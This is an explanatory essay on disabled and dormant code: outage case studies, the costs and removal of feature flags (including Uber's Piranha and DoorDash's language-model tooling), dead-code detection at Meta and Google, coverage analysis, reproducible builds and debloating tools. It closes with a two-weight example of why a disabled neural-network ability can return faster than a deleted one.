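LaunchDarkly sells feature flags as a service. Its customers' programs connect to its network to find out which flags are on. On 20 October 2025, a major failure at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, disrupted LaunchDarkly for about twelve hours. By 11:40 a.m. Pacific time, its web application had recovered. Eight minutes later, an internal change meant to reduce the load on that application moved flag traffic back to what LaunchDarkly calls "a legacy routing path with cold caches".

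A cache stores recent answers so that a system does not have to fetch them again. It is cold when it does not yet hold the answers the system needs, which can happen after a period of disuse. Customers' programs kept trying to connect, and the extra traffic overwhelmed LaunchDarkly's service. The company could not add servers because AWS had not fully recovered. At the worst point, about 99% of connections from customers' servers failed worldwide, and US service did not fully return until just after midnight.

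This was a true reactivation, although the old code may have contained no mistake. The path had presumably worked when it carried traffic every day and its caches were full. Unchanged code can fail when it is suddenly used again if something it relies on has lapsed. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, and LaunchDarkly's old path no longer had its stored data. LaunchDarkly also reported that its newer system had kept this traffic stable until staff turned that system off.

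The payments company Stripe had a related problem in July 2019. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) quotes and annotates the company's account. A fault in a three-month-old database upgrade caused a 27-minute outage. Engineers found the likely cause and went back to the previous version, which they knew to be stable. It ran well for about half an hour, then clashed with a recent configuration change and caused a second outage. The symptoms looked the same, so the team at first repeated the earlier fix.

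Surfing Complexity says its writer would also have rolled back, but points out that nobody can really return a distributed system (one spread over many machines) to an earlier state, because other parts of the system have changed since the old version last ran. Knight's rollback made things worse for the same reason.

### Whether deletion would have helped

| Incident | Had the code been in use? | What triggered the failure | True reactivation? | Would deletion have helped? |
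|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes, until 2003 | A reused flag and a missed server | Yes | Yes, if Knight had done it years earlier |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes, on Ariane 4 | A trajectory with faster horizontal acceleration | No, the routine never stopped | Only of the part that ran after lift-off |
| Google, December 2020 | Yes | An incomplete move to a new storage system | No, the old parts never stopped | Probably |
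| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes, daily | Disabling a test rule | No | Perhaps, if engineers had deleted the rule instead of disabling it |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | No | A policy with blank fields | No, first run | No, Google wanted the code |
| GitHub, April 2026 | No | Ordinary merges that an incomplete flag let through | No, first run | Yes, if GitHub had left the unfinished code out |
| *San Andreas*, 2005 | No, cut before release | A program written by an outsider | No | Yes |
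| LaunchDarkly, October 2025 | Yes | A change meant to reduce load | Yes | Uncertain |
| Stripe, July 2019 | Yes | A rollback after an earlier outage | Yes | Uncertain |

Only three of the nine incidents are true reactivations. In two of them, at LaunchDarkly and Stripe, the older software came back into use while staff were trying to recover from an earlier problem. Deleting the old routing path would have prevented LaunchDarkly from sending traffic there, but a company that keeps no earlier version loses one of the most common ways to recover from a bad update.

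Deletion can also cause failures. On 13 April 2026, an automated tool at GitHub deleted a record that other machines used to find a storage server. A temporary gap in the tool's source data had made the record look out of date. GitHub (2026) estimates that about 17.5 million requests failed as a result. The tool deleted a record rather than code, but a team cleaning up old code can also delete something still in use because it looks obsolete.

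Better handling of unexpected values would have prevented three of these failures. Ariane's oversized number, Cloudflare's missing object and Google's blank fields all reached code whose programmers had assumed such values would not occur. Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about its December outage and a longer one that November. Such handling would not have helped with Power Peg, because the flag that started it was valid.

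### Why these cases give no failure rate

These incidents do not show how often dormant code causes trouble. Companies tend to publish detailed accounts of outages that many customers noticed, while problems that engineers catch in testing or that affect only a few people often leave no public trace. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the systems in which old code sits for years without causing harm, and no one has that count.

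GitHub's report for April 2026 covers ten incidents, with causes that include a failed credential change, a limit applied to all users instead of one, and a flood of automated traffic from more than 600,000 addresses. GitHub attributes none of the ten to old code that ran again or to a faulty flag, and in one case engineers used a feature flag to turn off the faulty part. The merge fault happened in the same month, but GitHub covered it in a separate post, so it is missing from the monthly list. Someone who had heard only about the merge fault might overestimate the danger of flags.

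A run of incidents at one company is weak evidence as well. Cloudflare's December outage came 17 days after the November one, but Surfing Complexity warns against concluding much from that timing. If 12 accidents happen at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 19,000, so at least two will almost certainly fall in the same month.

Published accounts also leave out important details. Stripe, for example, did not say which configuration change clashed with the older database version, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a test before the rollback would have caught the problem.

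## Why disabled code stays in place and how feature flags are removed

Knight would have avoided its 2012 loss if it had deleted Power Peg in 2003. Even so, teams that use feature flags usually switch code off first and delete it later. They have good reasons for this order, but many put off the deletion for months or years.

### The case for switching code off first

Disabled code stays in place mainly because switching a flag is faster than undoing a deployment. According to GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021), undoing a faulty deployment can affect users and delay everyone else's changes. If the risky code is behind a flag, an engineer can turn it off in seconds and leave the rest of the deployment alone.

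GitLab, which makes software for managing programming projects, illustrates the saving with made-up units of effort. Building a feature takes 10 units, and adding a flag takes 1. If the feature causes an outage, recovery takes 2 units with a flag and 10 without. The total with an outage is therefore 13 units with a flag and 20 without, and the total with no outage is 11 and 10. On these figures, a flag saves effort on average when the chance of an outage is above 1 in 8. But GitLab leaves out the work of removing the flag afterwards. If that takes another unit, the break-even point rises to 1 in 4, so flags suit risky changes better than small ones.

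Flags also allow gradual release. GitLab's *Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags* gives the formula for turning on a feature for 25% of users. The program combines the flag's name with the user's ID number and scrambles them into a number from 0 to 99,999. The feature is on if the result is below 25,000. A given user always gets the same number, so anyone who has the feature at 1% keeps it at 10%. Companies use flags in a similar way for experiments that compare two versions of a product. Google runs thousands of these at once, according to Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*

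Teams keep some flags on purpose as emergency switches. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020) describes leaving a flag in place after full release so that staff can turn off a minor feature that might otherwise crash the whole app. GitLab's *Feature Flags*, a guide for on-call engineers, gives a staff chat command for disabling a flag and a second method in case the fault has made the first unavailable.

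Most of these benefits come early. GitLab suggests that two to four working days of full use are usually enough to judge a new feature, but its flags tend to stay for months.

### The costs of keeping both versions

Each on-off flag can double the number of possible states in a program, so n flags allow up to 2^n states. Ten flags allow 1,024, and 30 allow more than a billion.

Most combinations are harmless because most flags have nothing to do with each other. The trouble comes from the few that interact. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example adds a flag called `member_discount`, which takes 10% off the price for members. The new pricing function returns the full price, but the old one had already taken off the members' 10%. For an item that costs 100, a member pays:

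| `use_old_pricing` | `member_discount` | Price |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 100 |
| off | on | 90 |
| on | off | 90 |
| on | on | 81 |

A programmer who starts with both flags off and tests each one separately won't see the price of 81. If the shop then settles on the new pricing with the discount, the fault may go unnoticed until someone switches the old pricing back on, perhaps in an emergency.

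GitLab asks developers to test every flag both on and off. Its main test environment turns all flags on by default, so the old version is tested automatically only if somebody writes a test for it. Even with such tests, GitLab acknowledges that each extra flag makes it less certain that the tests cover every combination.

Disabled code can also run by accident. Uber's apps fetch their flag values from a central service at startup, and Uber warns that an error in that service could cause code that developers thought was unreachable to run. *Feature Flags usage in GitLab development and operations*, an internal proposal by a GitLab engineer, rymai (2023), links flags to three production incidents but does not describe them.

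### Why flags accumulate

By 2020 Uber had more than 6,000 feature flags. InfoQ (2020) quotes three reasons from Uber's engineers for why stale flags stayed in the code: the records did not make clear which flags were stale, the people responsible had moved on, and developers had little incentive to clean up. Stale flags are hard to identify because a flag that is on for every user may be obsolete or may be an emergency switch that somebody still wants.

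Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, measured how feature flags build up in GitLab and in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. Both projects define their flags in known places, so Tërnava could reconstruct each flag's history from the record of source code changes. Tërnava counted the lines that developers added to or removed from one file in Kubernetes, and the files they created or deleted in GitLab, which gives each flag its own file.

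| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to August 2025 | July 2020 to August 2025 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still in the code | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |

The medians include flags that are still in the code, because many of the longest-lived flags have not yet been removed and leaving them out would make lifespans look too short. Tërnava used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If 100 flags reach an age of 30 days and developers remove 10 of them at that age, the estimated share surviving is 0.9. If 50 flags are still in the code at 60 days and developers remove 5 of them at that age, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The median is the age at which the share reaches one half.

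Flags in both projects last about six release cycles, so much of the difference in days may come from Kubernetes's slower releases. Six cycles would make each Kubernetes cycle about 120 days long, but Tërnava describes Kubernetes releases as roughly quarterly. With a 91-day cycle, Kubernetes flags would last eight cycles.

The Kubernetes totals seem to count up to 211 existing flags as both removed and added, because developers rewrote or re-sorted the list of flags three times. Without these false entries, the totals would be about 392 additions and 237 removals. The stock of 155 would not change, but the share of flags later removed would fall from 74% to 60%. Tërnava reports that the rewrites had little effect on lifespans. But the lifespan data cover 447 removed flags, which is hard to reconcile with 237 real removals, so the median lifespan is less certain for Kubernetes than for GitLab.

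The number of feature flags in GitLab grew mostly at the start. It rose from one to 335 in the second half of 2020, partly because developers moved 222 existing flags into the main codebase. It averaged 394 over the whole period, so it must have been near or above its present level for much of that time. The number in Kubernetes has grown more steadily, by about 13 flags a year since March 2019.

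Tërnava's study shows that flags can accumulate even in projects that mean them to be temporary. Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab are already older than any flag those projects have removed. Two projects are too few to give a rate for the whole industry, however. Both are open source and have rules for removing flags, so companies without such rules may do worse. The study also counted flags, not failures, and many of the flags may still be useful. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that only 1,659 of more than 56,000 flags at the delivery company DoorDash, or about 3%, were stale in May 2026.

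### Removing a flag step by step

To remove a flag, a programmer first finds every place that uses it, including settings files, helper functions and tests. The programmer then checks the flag's value in production. The source code usually contains a default value, but customers may get a different one. If the default is off and the company has turned the flag on for everyone, a programmer who trusts the default will delete the code that customers are using.

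The programmer then replaces the flag with its final value and simplifies the code. This example is adapted from Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language*:

```
if location_enabled() or x > 0:
    return x + 1
return 2
```

If the flag is permanently on, `location_enabled()` becomes `True`. "True or anything" is always true, so the function always returns `x + 1`, and the programmer deletes the `if` and the last line, which can never run. If the flag is permanently off, the condition becomes `x > 0` and both `return` lines have to stay. Using the wrong value would change the result whenever `x` is zero or less.

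Deleting one branch may leave other code unused, such as a function that only that branch called. The programmer deletes this code too, along with the tests for that branch.

Developers should delete the flag's setting last. Circle's *Feature Flag Removal* describes an incident at the financial technology company in which a developer deleted a flag from the settings before the new code reached production, and the web application crashed because it still needed the flag's value. Flipper's *Feature Flag Fails & Guardrails* describes a similar mistake at a company that sells a flag service. An engineer triple-checked that the main version of the source code no longer contained the flags, but forgot to deploy that version to production before archiving the flags.

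A flag's setting can also cause problems if it is left behind after the code is removed. At GitLab, the flag's record stays in the database until someone deletes it, so a later flag with the same name could pick up the old value.

### Automatic removal with rules and language models

Uber built a tool called Piranha to automate most of this work. It takes the flag's name, the version to keep and the flag's author. It represents the program as a syntax tree, a diagram of how its expressions fit together. Piranha then finds the places that read the flag, applies fixed rules like the ones in the example above, and sends the author a proposed change to review. By March 2020 Uber had used it to remove about 2,000 flags. Piranha did not handle flags that hold a number instead of true or false, and Uber decided that a complete search for unreachable code would be impractical.

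Ketkar and colleagues describe Piranha's successor, which works across several programming languages. Between April and November 2023, it proposed 4,701 flag removals at Uber. About 56% of the Android removals and 60% of the iOS removals passed all automated checks. In a sample of 233 that did not pass, the tool had left the removal unfinished in 171 cases and deleted too much code in 23. The excessive deletions stopped the program from compiling, so developers could not have missed them.

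Uber's developers had merged 1,431 of the proposals by the time of the paper. Another 1,410 had passed every check and were waiting for review, so a faster editing tool alone would not have cleared the backlog.

Chandratre and Datar describe a system at DoorDash that uses language models to make the edits. One model looks up the flag's current value in production and lists the files that mention it, and an engineer confirms the value. Another model then edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests, tries to fix any failures and submits the change for review. Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 45, 31 without changes and 14 after revision.

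On average, each removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. DoorDash estimates that the same work takes an engineer one to two hours, but it did not measure this. At $4.79 each, removing all 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for review.

In all five failures, the model removed most of the code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to finish the job. This is less serious than deleting the wrong version, because leftover code usually can't run once its flag is gone. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 removals, but the sample is small. Even if one removal in 20 caused a bug, 50 removals would have about an 8% chance of producing none. In one breakdown in the paper, six of the 14 revisions were due to the model's incorrect changes to tests, but another lists only missing tests and leftover code.

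Google combines rules and language models to remove flags. Its earlier rule-based tool for C++ programs missed some cases. In the newer system, ordinary code search finds the flag, a language model makes the edits, and automated checks confirm that the flag is gone and the program still works. Nikolov and colleagues found that tests were the hardest part, especially those that cover several flags at once. They give no success rate for flag removal, but they report that Google had to slow down some of its AI-assisted code changes to avoid overwhelming reviewers.

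The figures from Uber and DoorDash do not show which method is better. DoorDash's 90% includes removals that needed another attempt, while Uber's 56% to 60% is the share that passed automated checks. DoorDash's first-attempt figure was 88%, but its model had already tested and repaired its own work. The two companies also have different code and checks. Nobody has published a test of both methods on the same flags.

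Chandratre and Datar argue that tools like Piranha cannot handle DoorDash's code, because the flag's name, the function that reads it and the decision that depends on it are in different files. This may overstate the limits of these tools, since Piranha can follow simple helper functions and the example from Ketkar and colleagues spans two files. Rule-based tools are also much faster. Piranha's successor took about 10 seconds per flag in a trial of 24 flags.

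### Expiry dates, owners and flag names

GitLab limits how long most flags may stay. Flags that protect a deployment may stay for two months, flags that hide unfinished work for four, and flags for beta features or experiments for six. Flags for operating the service have no limit, but engineers must review them every 12 months. It is unclear how well the limits work. GitLab had 591 flags when rymai proposed the limits in November 2023, and Tërnava counted 403 in August 2025. The number may have fallen, but GitLab keeps some flags in a second directory that Tërnava does not mention, so the two counts may cover different sets.

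GitLab also requires every flag to name the group that owns it. This should help with one of Uber's problems, because a group usually remains when an employee leaves. But the group may still not remove the flag. At Uber, reviewers had acted on only 37% of the proposals from Piranha's successor.

The argument for never reusing a flag name is based on Knight's loss and how flags work, rather than on statistics. GitLab follows this rule when it gradually releases changes to how it stores formatted text. Each release gets a new flag that starts switched off, so a setting from the previous release cannot carry over. Using a new name takes almost no effort unless the system has run out of room for flags, so the rule is probably worth following despite the little evidence for it.

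Some practitioners recommend removing an old flag before adding a new one. Tërnava suggested this rule for projects that gain five or more flags a month, but based that threshold on the same two projects and did not test whether the rule helps.

GitLab also encourages developers to prepare a flag's removal when they create it. The developer saves the necessary edits in a separate file, and a tool applies them later. The developer writes the edits while the code is still fresh in memory, but they may no longer fit if others change the surrounding code. GitLab's instructions include no figures on how often the method succeeds.

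### When deletion breaks something

A common objection to deleting code promptly is that something may still depend on it, and sometimes something does. Of the removals proposed by Piranha's successor, Uber's reviewers rejected 182 because the flags were still in use, about one in ten of the proposals they had acted on.

GitLab's *Zero-downtime upgrade causes pipeline job retries to fail with missing ref error* describes a failure that began with the removal of a flag. It happened during upgrades that replace the software on a few machines at a time to avoid interrupting service. The machines handling web requests had the new version, which had no flag and always used the new behaviour, while those doing background work still had the old version with the flag off.

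When a job finished, the old machines deleted a temporary reference to its code but not the note in shared storage that recorded the reference, because the instruction to delete the note was behind the flag. If someone then retried the job, a new machine found the note and did not create the reference again, so the job failed. As at Knight, machines with different versions of the software handled the same data differently.

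GitLab's developers had removed this flag without ever turning it on by default. GitLab later proposed that every flag be on by default for at least one release before removal. For flags that affect shared data, GitLab now recommends spreading the change over three releases. Developers first make the old and new behaviour safe to run together, then move everything to the new behaviour, and finally delete the flag and the old code.

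Removing a flag can also switch on a feature that somebody had disabled. Some customers run GitLab on their own machines and turn off features that are on by default. rymai points out that when developers remove the flag, the feature comes back on and the customer cannot return to the old behaviour.

These problems are good reasons to delete code in stages, but not to keep it indefinitely. Waiting can make a hidden dependency harder to find, because the people who know about it may leave. Deleted code remains in the version history, so a team can restore it, although rebuilding and deploying the program takes longer than changing a setting. Increment's *Ask an expert* acknowledges that teams sometimes have to revive a retired feature at short notice, and suggests keeping flags for a while only for the features most likely to return. That is a sensible compromise if the team keeps testing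 those features, since they may otherwise stop working with the rest of the system.

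## How engineers show that code is gone

Engineers who say an old function is gone may mean that nothing uses it, that they have deleted it from the source code, or that no running machine still has it. These claims need different evidence. In the online shop from the earlier examples, `old_pricing` could be unused but still in the source. It could also have been deleted from the source but remain on a server that missed an update.

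### Tracing what a program can reach

A tool can look for unused code by building a dependency graph, in which each piece of code is a point with arrows to the pieces it uses. The tool starts from the programs people run and follows the arrows. Any code it never reaches is a candidate for deletion.

Google's Phil Norman gives an example with two programs, each of which has its own library (a collection of reusable code) and also uses a shared one:

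```
main1 -> lib1, shared
main2 -> lib2, shared
```

If people still run `main1` but nobody has run `main2` for over a year, the tool marks `main1`, `lib1` and `shared` as live. Engineers can then delete `main2` and `lib2` together.

No tool can answer the same question correctly for every line of every program. Suppose one could, and consider this code:

```
some_program()
old_pricing(order)
```

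If `some_program` never calls `old_pricing` itself, `old_pricing` runs only if `some_program` finishes. The tool could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, usually assume that a program might take either branch of an "if" unless they can rule one out, so they tend to keep some code that never runs. Relying on usage logs tends to cause the opposite error, removing code that is still needed. If a shop's software produces a tax report every 31 December, logs from January to November will not show it, and a tool that relied on them would delete the code for it. Even a full year of logs can be too short. If a function runs at random times, once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that it won't run in a given year.

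### How Meta combines code analysis and usage logs

Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses both kinds of evidence in its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF). SCARF builds a dependency graph from information that Meta's compilers produce, in enough detail to find a single unused variable. It then adds records of what runs in production. These help with code like the following, simplified from Meta's example:

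```
pages = {
  "/home/": HomeController,
  "/photos/": PhotosController
}
```

The server looks up the address a visitor requests and runs the code listed for it. Static analysis can't determine whether anyone will ever request `/photos/`. If the logs show that nobody does, SCARF can delete the entry and the code listed with it.

SCARF can also delete cycles of dead code. Suppose `old_pricing` and `old_tax` call each other and nothing else calls either of them. Earlier versions of SCARF looked for code that nothing referred to, so they would have kept both functions. The current version examines the whole graph and can delete the pair because no live program leads to it. Meta reports that this change increased the amount of dead code removed from one of its largest codebases by nearly 50%, but does not say how much of the increase came from cycles.

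Calls made by name are harder to detect. In some languages, a program can store a function's name as text and call the function using that text, so the graph may have no arrow to the function. SCARF therefore also searches Meta's code for the name and holds off on deleting the function if the name appears elsewhere. This search leaves some dead code in place, and it could still miss a name that a program assembles from parts, such as "old_" and "pricing".

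By October 2023, SCARF, Meta's system for removing dead code, had deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests, an average of about 270 lines each. Meta says this took five years. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) seems to place 104 million lines in a single year, but it probably combines figures from two periods. Engineers review most of the requests, but in some languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge them automatically. Meta acknowledges that SCARF has sometimes analyzed indirect calls incorrectly and that wrong deletions have reached production, but it doesn't say how many.

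Meta's *automating data removal* (2023) explains that before SCARF deletes stored data, it notifies the responsible team and later blocks every attempt to read or write the data. Any program that still needs the data gets an error while the data still exists. This is a better test than logs alone, but it can miss a yearly use unless the block lasts a year.

Deciding whether to delete code can be difficult even when the evidence about its use is clear. Meta gives the example of a withdrawn product that still receives one request a day. SCARF will not delete it automatically because someone is using it, but an engineer can overrule the system. In that case, "unused" means that the company has decided to stop supporting the remaining users.

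### How Google handles tests

Google's system, Sensenmann, works with whole programs and libraries. Google's build system records which libraries each program needs, and the company's internal programs log each run.

Automated tests complicate this method. Google's test for `lib2` keeps running after everyone has stopped using `main2`. If test runs counted as use, Sensenmann could never delete `lib2` or any other tested code. To avoid this, Sensenmann links each library and its test with arrows in both directions, so it keeps or deletes them together. It often has to guess which test belongs to which library by comparing their names.

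Norman reports that Sensenmann proposes more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Google also keeps a list of exceptions, including sample code and programs that run where it cannot collect logs. Neither Google nor Meta gives an error rate, so their figures do not show which system is safer.

Deleting code is still a small part of programmers' work. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) reports that the keyword "dead" appeared in only 0.52% of the company's code changes. Words such as "remove" and "delete" appeared in 7.26%, but those changes may concern things other than dead code.

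### Coverage analysis in aviation

Engineers can confirm that they have deleted `old_pricing` from the source by searching for its name, but this method only finds code that somebody thought to look for. Aviation developers also use structural coverage analysis, which can reveal leftover code that nobody remembers.

Developers write tests from the software's requirements, run them, and record which parts of the program ran, a measure called structural coverage. For each part that did not run, they investigate whether a test or requirement is missing, the code should not be there, or it is deactivated code they kept on purpose. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, explain that checking tests against requirements will generally find missing functions, but structural coverage is needed to find extra ones. They were writing about the aviation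 software standard DO-178B, but its successor, DO-178C, did not significantly change the text, according to *Object Code Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, a company that sells testing tools.

Some leftovers are visible only under strict measures of coverage. Consider this code:

```
if use_old or order.is_export:
    price = old_pricing(order)
```

If `use_old` is permanently false, an export order still runs both lines, so a check that every line has run will pass. Modified condition/decision coverage, which is used for the most critical aircraft software, also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. No test can show this for `use_old`, so the analysis reveals the leftover condition.

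To find dead code, NASA recommends 100% coverage in unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Tests based on requirements are more reliable for this purpose. A unit test for `old_pricing` calls the function directly, so the function counts as covered even if the shop never uses it. Google's tests for unused libraries cause the same problem.

Chilenski and Kurtz also asked whether developers should measure coverage in the source code, in the object code that a compiler produces from it, or in the final executable. They considered the 32 ways a function could be present in or absent from the requirements, the design and each of the three forms of code. Thirty of these could indicate a problem. Each method had an advantage in four of the 30, and no method had one in the other 18. For example, source coverage is better at finding code that never reached the executable, while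 executable coverage is better at finding code that appears nowhere else. They concluded that all three methods are incomplete. But the executable matters most for showing what a machine can run.

### Connecting the source to the executable

Even if the source no longer contains `old_pricing`, engineers need to show that the installed program came from that source. They can do this with a reproducible build, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. An independent party can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the distributed file.

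*They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes this from semantic reproducibility, which requires only that two files behave identically. That weaker standard cannot show that code is gone, because a program with an unreachable copy of `old_pricing` behaves just like one without it.

Many builds fail the stricter test for harmless reasons. The file may include the build time or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer, or the rebuild may use a slightly newer tool. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four public registries, where programmers share code. The table gives their results for packages without a record linking the file to its source and build process. The last column is the product of the other two.

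| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Share of all packages that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

These figures are generous because Solarin and colleagues counted files as matching if they differed only in details such as timestamps or documentation, and left out packages with no link to public source code. But a mismatch is not evidence of tampering or leftover code. In one case, the files differed because the original build used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6.

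Results are better where one project controls how its packages are built. A study summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes reproducible software, found that up to 93% of packages in the Nix system were identical byte for byte when rebuilt in 2024. In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, started blocking new packages that it cannot reproduce (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*), though Gevers later added that there would be exceptions. Docker images, which bundle a program with the software it needs, are reproducible much less often. A study of 2,000 projects, described in the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), found that only 56% produced a working image, and only 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes to the build settings.

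A successful rebuild doesn't rule out every problem. If both parties use the same compromised compiler, they may get the same compromised program.

### Checking every server and stored copy

Engineers who trust one copy of the program can compare it with the copies on their servers by using a cryptographic hash. This is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. Changing even one byte almost certainly changes the hash. A common version, SHA-256, has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so two different files are extremely unlikely to share one by accident. Here are invented results for the shop, with the middle of each value left out:

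```
approved build   9c41...e07b
server 1         9c41...e07b
server 2         9c41...e07b
server 10        52fa...318d
```

Server 10 has a different file and needs attention. A check like this would have shown, before the market opened, that Knight's eighth server differed from the others. Engineers should also compare each server with the approved build, because ten servers that all missed an update would still match each other.

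The check covers only the servers on the engineers' list, so the list must be complete. It also covers only files on disk. A program that started before the update may keep running the old version from memory until someone restarts it. If an attacker controls a server, that server may report a false hash.

Even after every server passes, other copies can bring the code back. The most immediate risk is usually the rollback package, an earlier version that a company keeps ready in case an update fails. Knight's rollback restored Power Peg. Backups can do the same if staff rebuild a failed server from an old one. Meta treats backups as a last protection against wrong deletions, so deleted data can remain in them after it is removed from the live system.

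Deleted code stays in the version history, but it cannot run from there. A company that keeps old versions for recovery can claim that no running machine has the code, but not that the code no longer exists. To make the stronger claim, it also has to find and delete stored packages and backups, or wait for them to expire.

### Tools that strip code from finished programs

Debloating tools automatically remove code that a particular user does not need. For example, someone who only decompresses files might want a compression program without the code for compressing them. Test-driven tools run the program on examples of the wanted features and remove code that the examples do not seem to need. Static tools trace dependencies instead.

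Both kinds make many mistakes. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs. The tools produced usable versions of the medium- and high-complexity programs only 22% of the time, and only 13% of all attempts gave a program that was both correct and robust.

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured the errors more directly. They chose one function for each of 11 programs and worked out by hand which code it needed, including code for handling errors. Two researchers did this separately for each program and agreed closely. The team then compared the results with the output of seven tools:

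| Tool | Method | Needed code removed | Unneeded code left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Tests | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
| Chisel | Tests | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Cov | Tests | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
| CovA | Tests and static analysis | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
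| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

These are averages over the programs each tool could process. The first four tools are not directly comparable with the last three, because a function can contain many lines. The pattern is still clear and matches the errors of static analysis and usage logs in larger systems.

A program can lose code it needs and still pass its tests, because many of the missing lines handle situations the tests never create. The file-deletion program `rm` has a check that stops it from following the special folder entries for "this folder" and "the folder above". Blade removed that check, and when it then tested the altered program, `rm` deleted a system directory in the test environment.

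Partial removal can be more dangerous than leaving a feature in place. CovA reduced the compression program `gzip` to its decompression feature but kept fragments of the compression code. If a user asked this version to compress a file, it deleted the original without creating a compressed copy. The unmodified program would have compressed the file correctly, and complete removal should have left no compression code to run.

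*A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (Klauke, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems in three tools for Java. All three removed code that a program loads by name while running. Loading code this way also causes trouble for SCARF. When the researchers ran the 13 output files with missing code, nine crashed and four kept running but behaved differently.

The silent changes came from how Java selects between related functions. Suppose the shop has a general `price` function and a special version for members. If a tool removes the special version, Java may use the general one, so members pay the wrong price and no error appears. Klauke and colleagues wrote their 59 test cases to expose weaknesses, so the results do not show how often the tools would fail on ordinary programs.

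### Why engineers can check for particular code

Engineers can check whether code is gone because a program is a finite list of instructions, each in a definite place. A compiler can produce a map of where each function begins. Engineers can also build the shop's program with and without `old_pricing` and compare the two files byte by byte. Reproducible Builds maintains diffoscope, a tool that locates such differences and shows them in readable form.

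The map can omit a function whose instructions are still in the program. To make the program run faster, a compiler may copy a short function's instructions into each place that calls it, and the function's name then disappears. Rebuilding from source without the function avoids this problem, because the compiler has nothing to copy.

All these comparisons check only for particular instructions. They can show that `old_pricing` is absent from a server, but another function might still calculate the same prices. To rule that out, engineers would have to test the program's behaviour or read the rest of its code.

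## What disabling and deleting mean for a neural network

To show that old code is gone from a server, engineers look for its instructions. A neural network has no separate instructions for each thing it can do. It runs much the same calculation on every input, and its abilities depend on the values of its weights. Still, the loss at Knight Capital suggests an argument about AI models:

1. Models keep abilities that they do not show in ordinary use.
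2. An ordinary change can bring such an ability back.
3. Nobody may have tested the ability in the setting where it returns.
4. So deleting an unwanted ability is safer than disabling it.

Each step has a counterpart at Knight. The company left Power Peg on its servers and accidentally restarted it without a working counter. It could have avoided the loss by deleting the code years earlier.

The argument needs changes before it applies to models, because Power Peg was a distinct piece of software with a name, a first and last line, and a flag that started it. No file lists a language model's abilities, and nothing in the model calls one of them separately. Even their number depends on the tester, who may count chemistry as one ability or as hundreds. "Disabled" and "deleted" therefore need definitions that do not depend on finding a piece of code.

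### A network with two weights

The difference is easiest to see in a network with only two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input x by a and then by b, so its output is

y = a · b · x

Suppose x is always 1 and the correct output is 6. The loss is ½(y − 6)², and its slopes are

slope for a = (y − 6) · b · x

slope for b = (y − 6) · a · x

The learning rate is 0.1. The slope for each weight contains the other weight, so a large value of a makes b change quickly.

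Suppose a developer trains the network until a = 2 and b = 3, which gives an output of 6, and then disables it by setting b to 0, which drops the output to 0. In the next training step, the slope for a is zero because b is zero, but the slope for b is −6 × 2 = −12. So b rises to 1.2 and the output rises to 2.4. Two more steps bring the output to 4.67 and then 6.03.

A network that starts with a = b = 0.1 learns much more slowly. Both slopes are about −0.6, so each weight rises only to about 0.16 and the output to about 0.026. If both weights are exactly zero, both slopes are zero, and the weights never change however long training lasts.

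| Starting weights | Output at the start | Output after one step | Steps to come within 0.1 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 9 |
| a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The networks in the first and last rows output 0 for every input, so you can't tell them apart by testing their outputs. They differ only in what the developer left behind, which determines how fast the ability returns.

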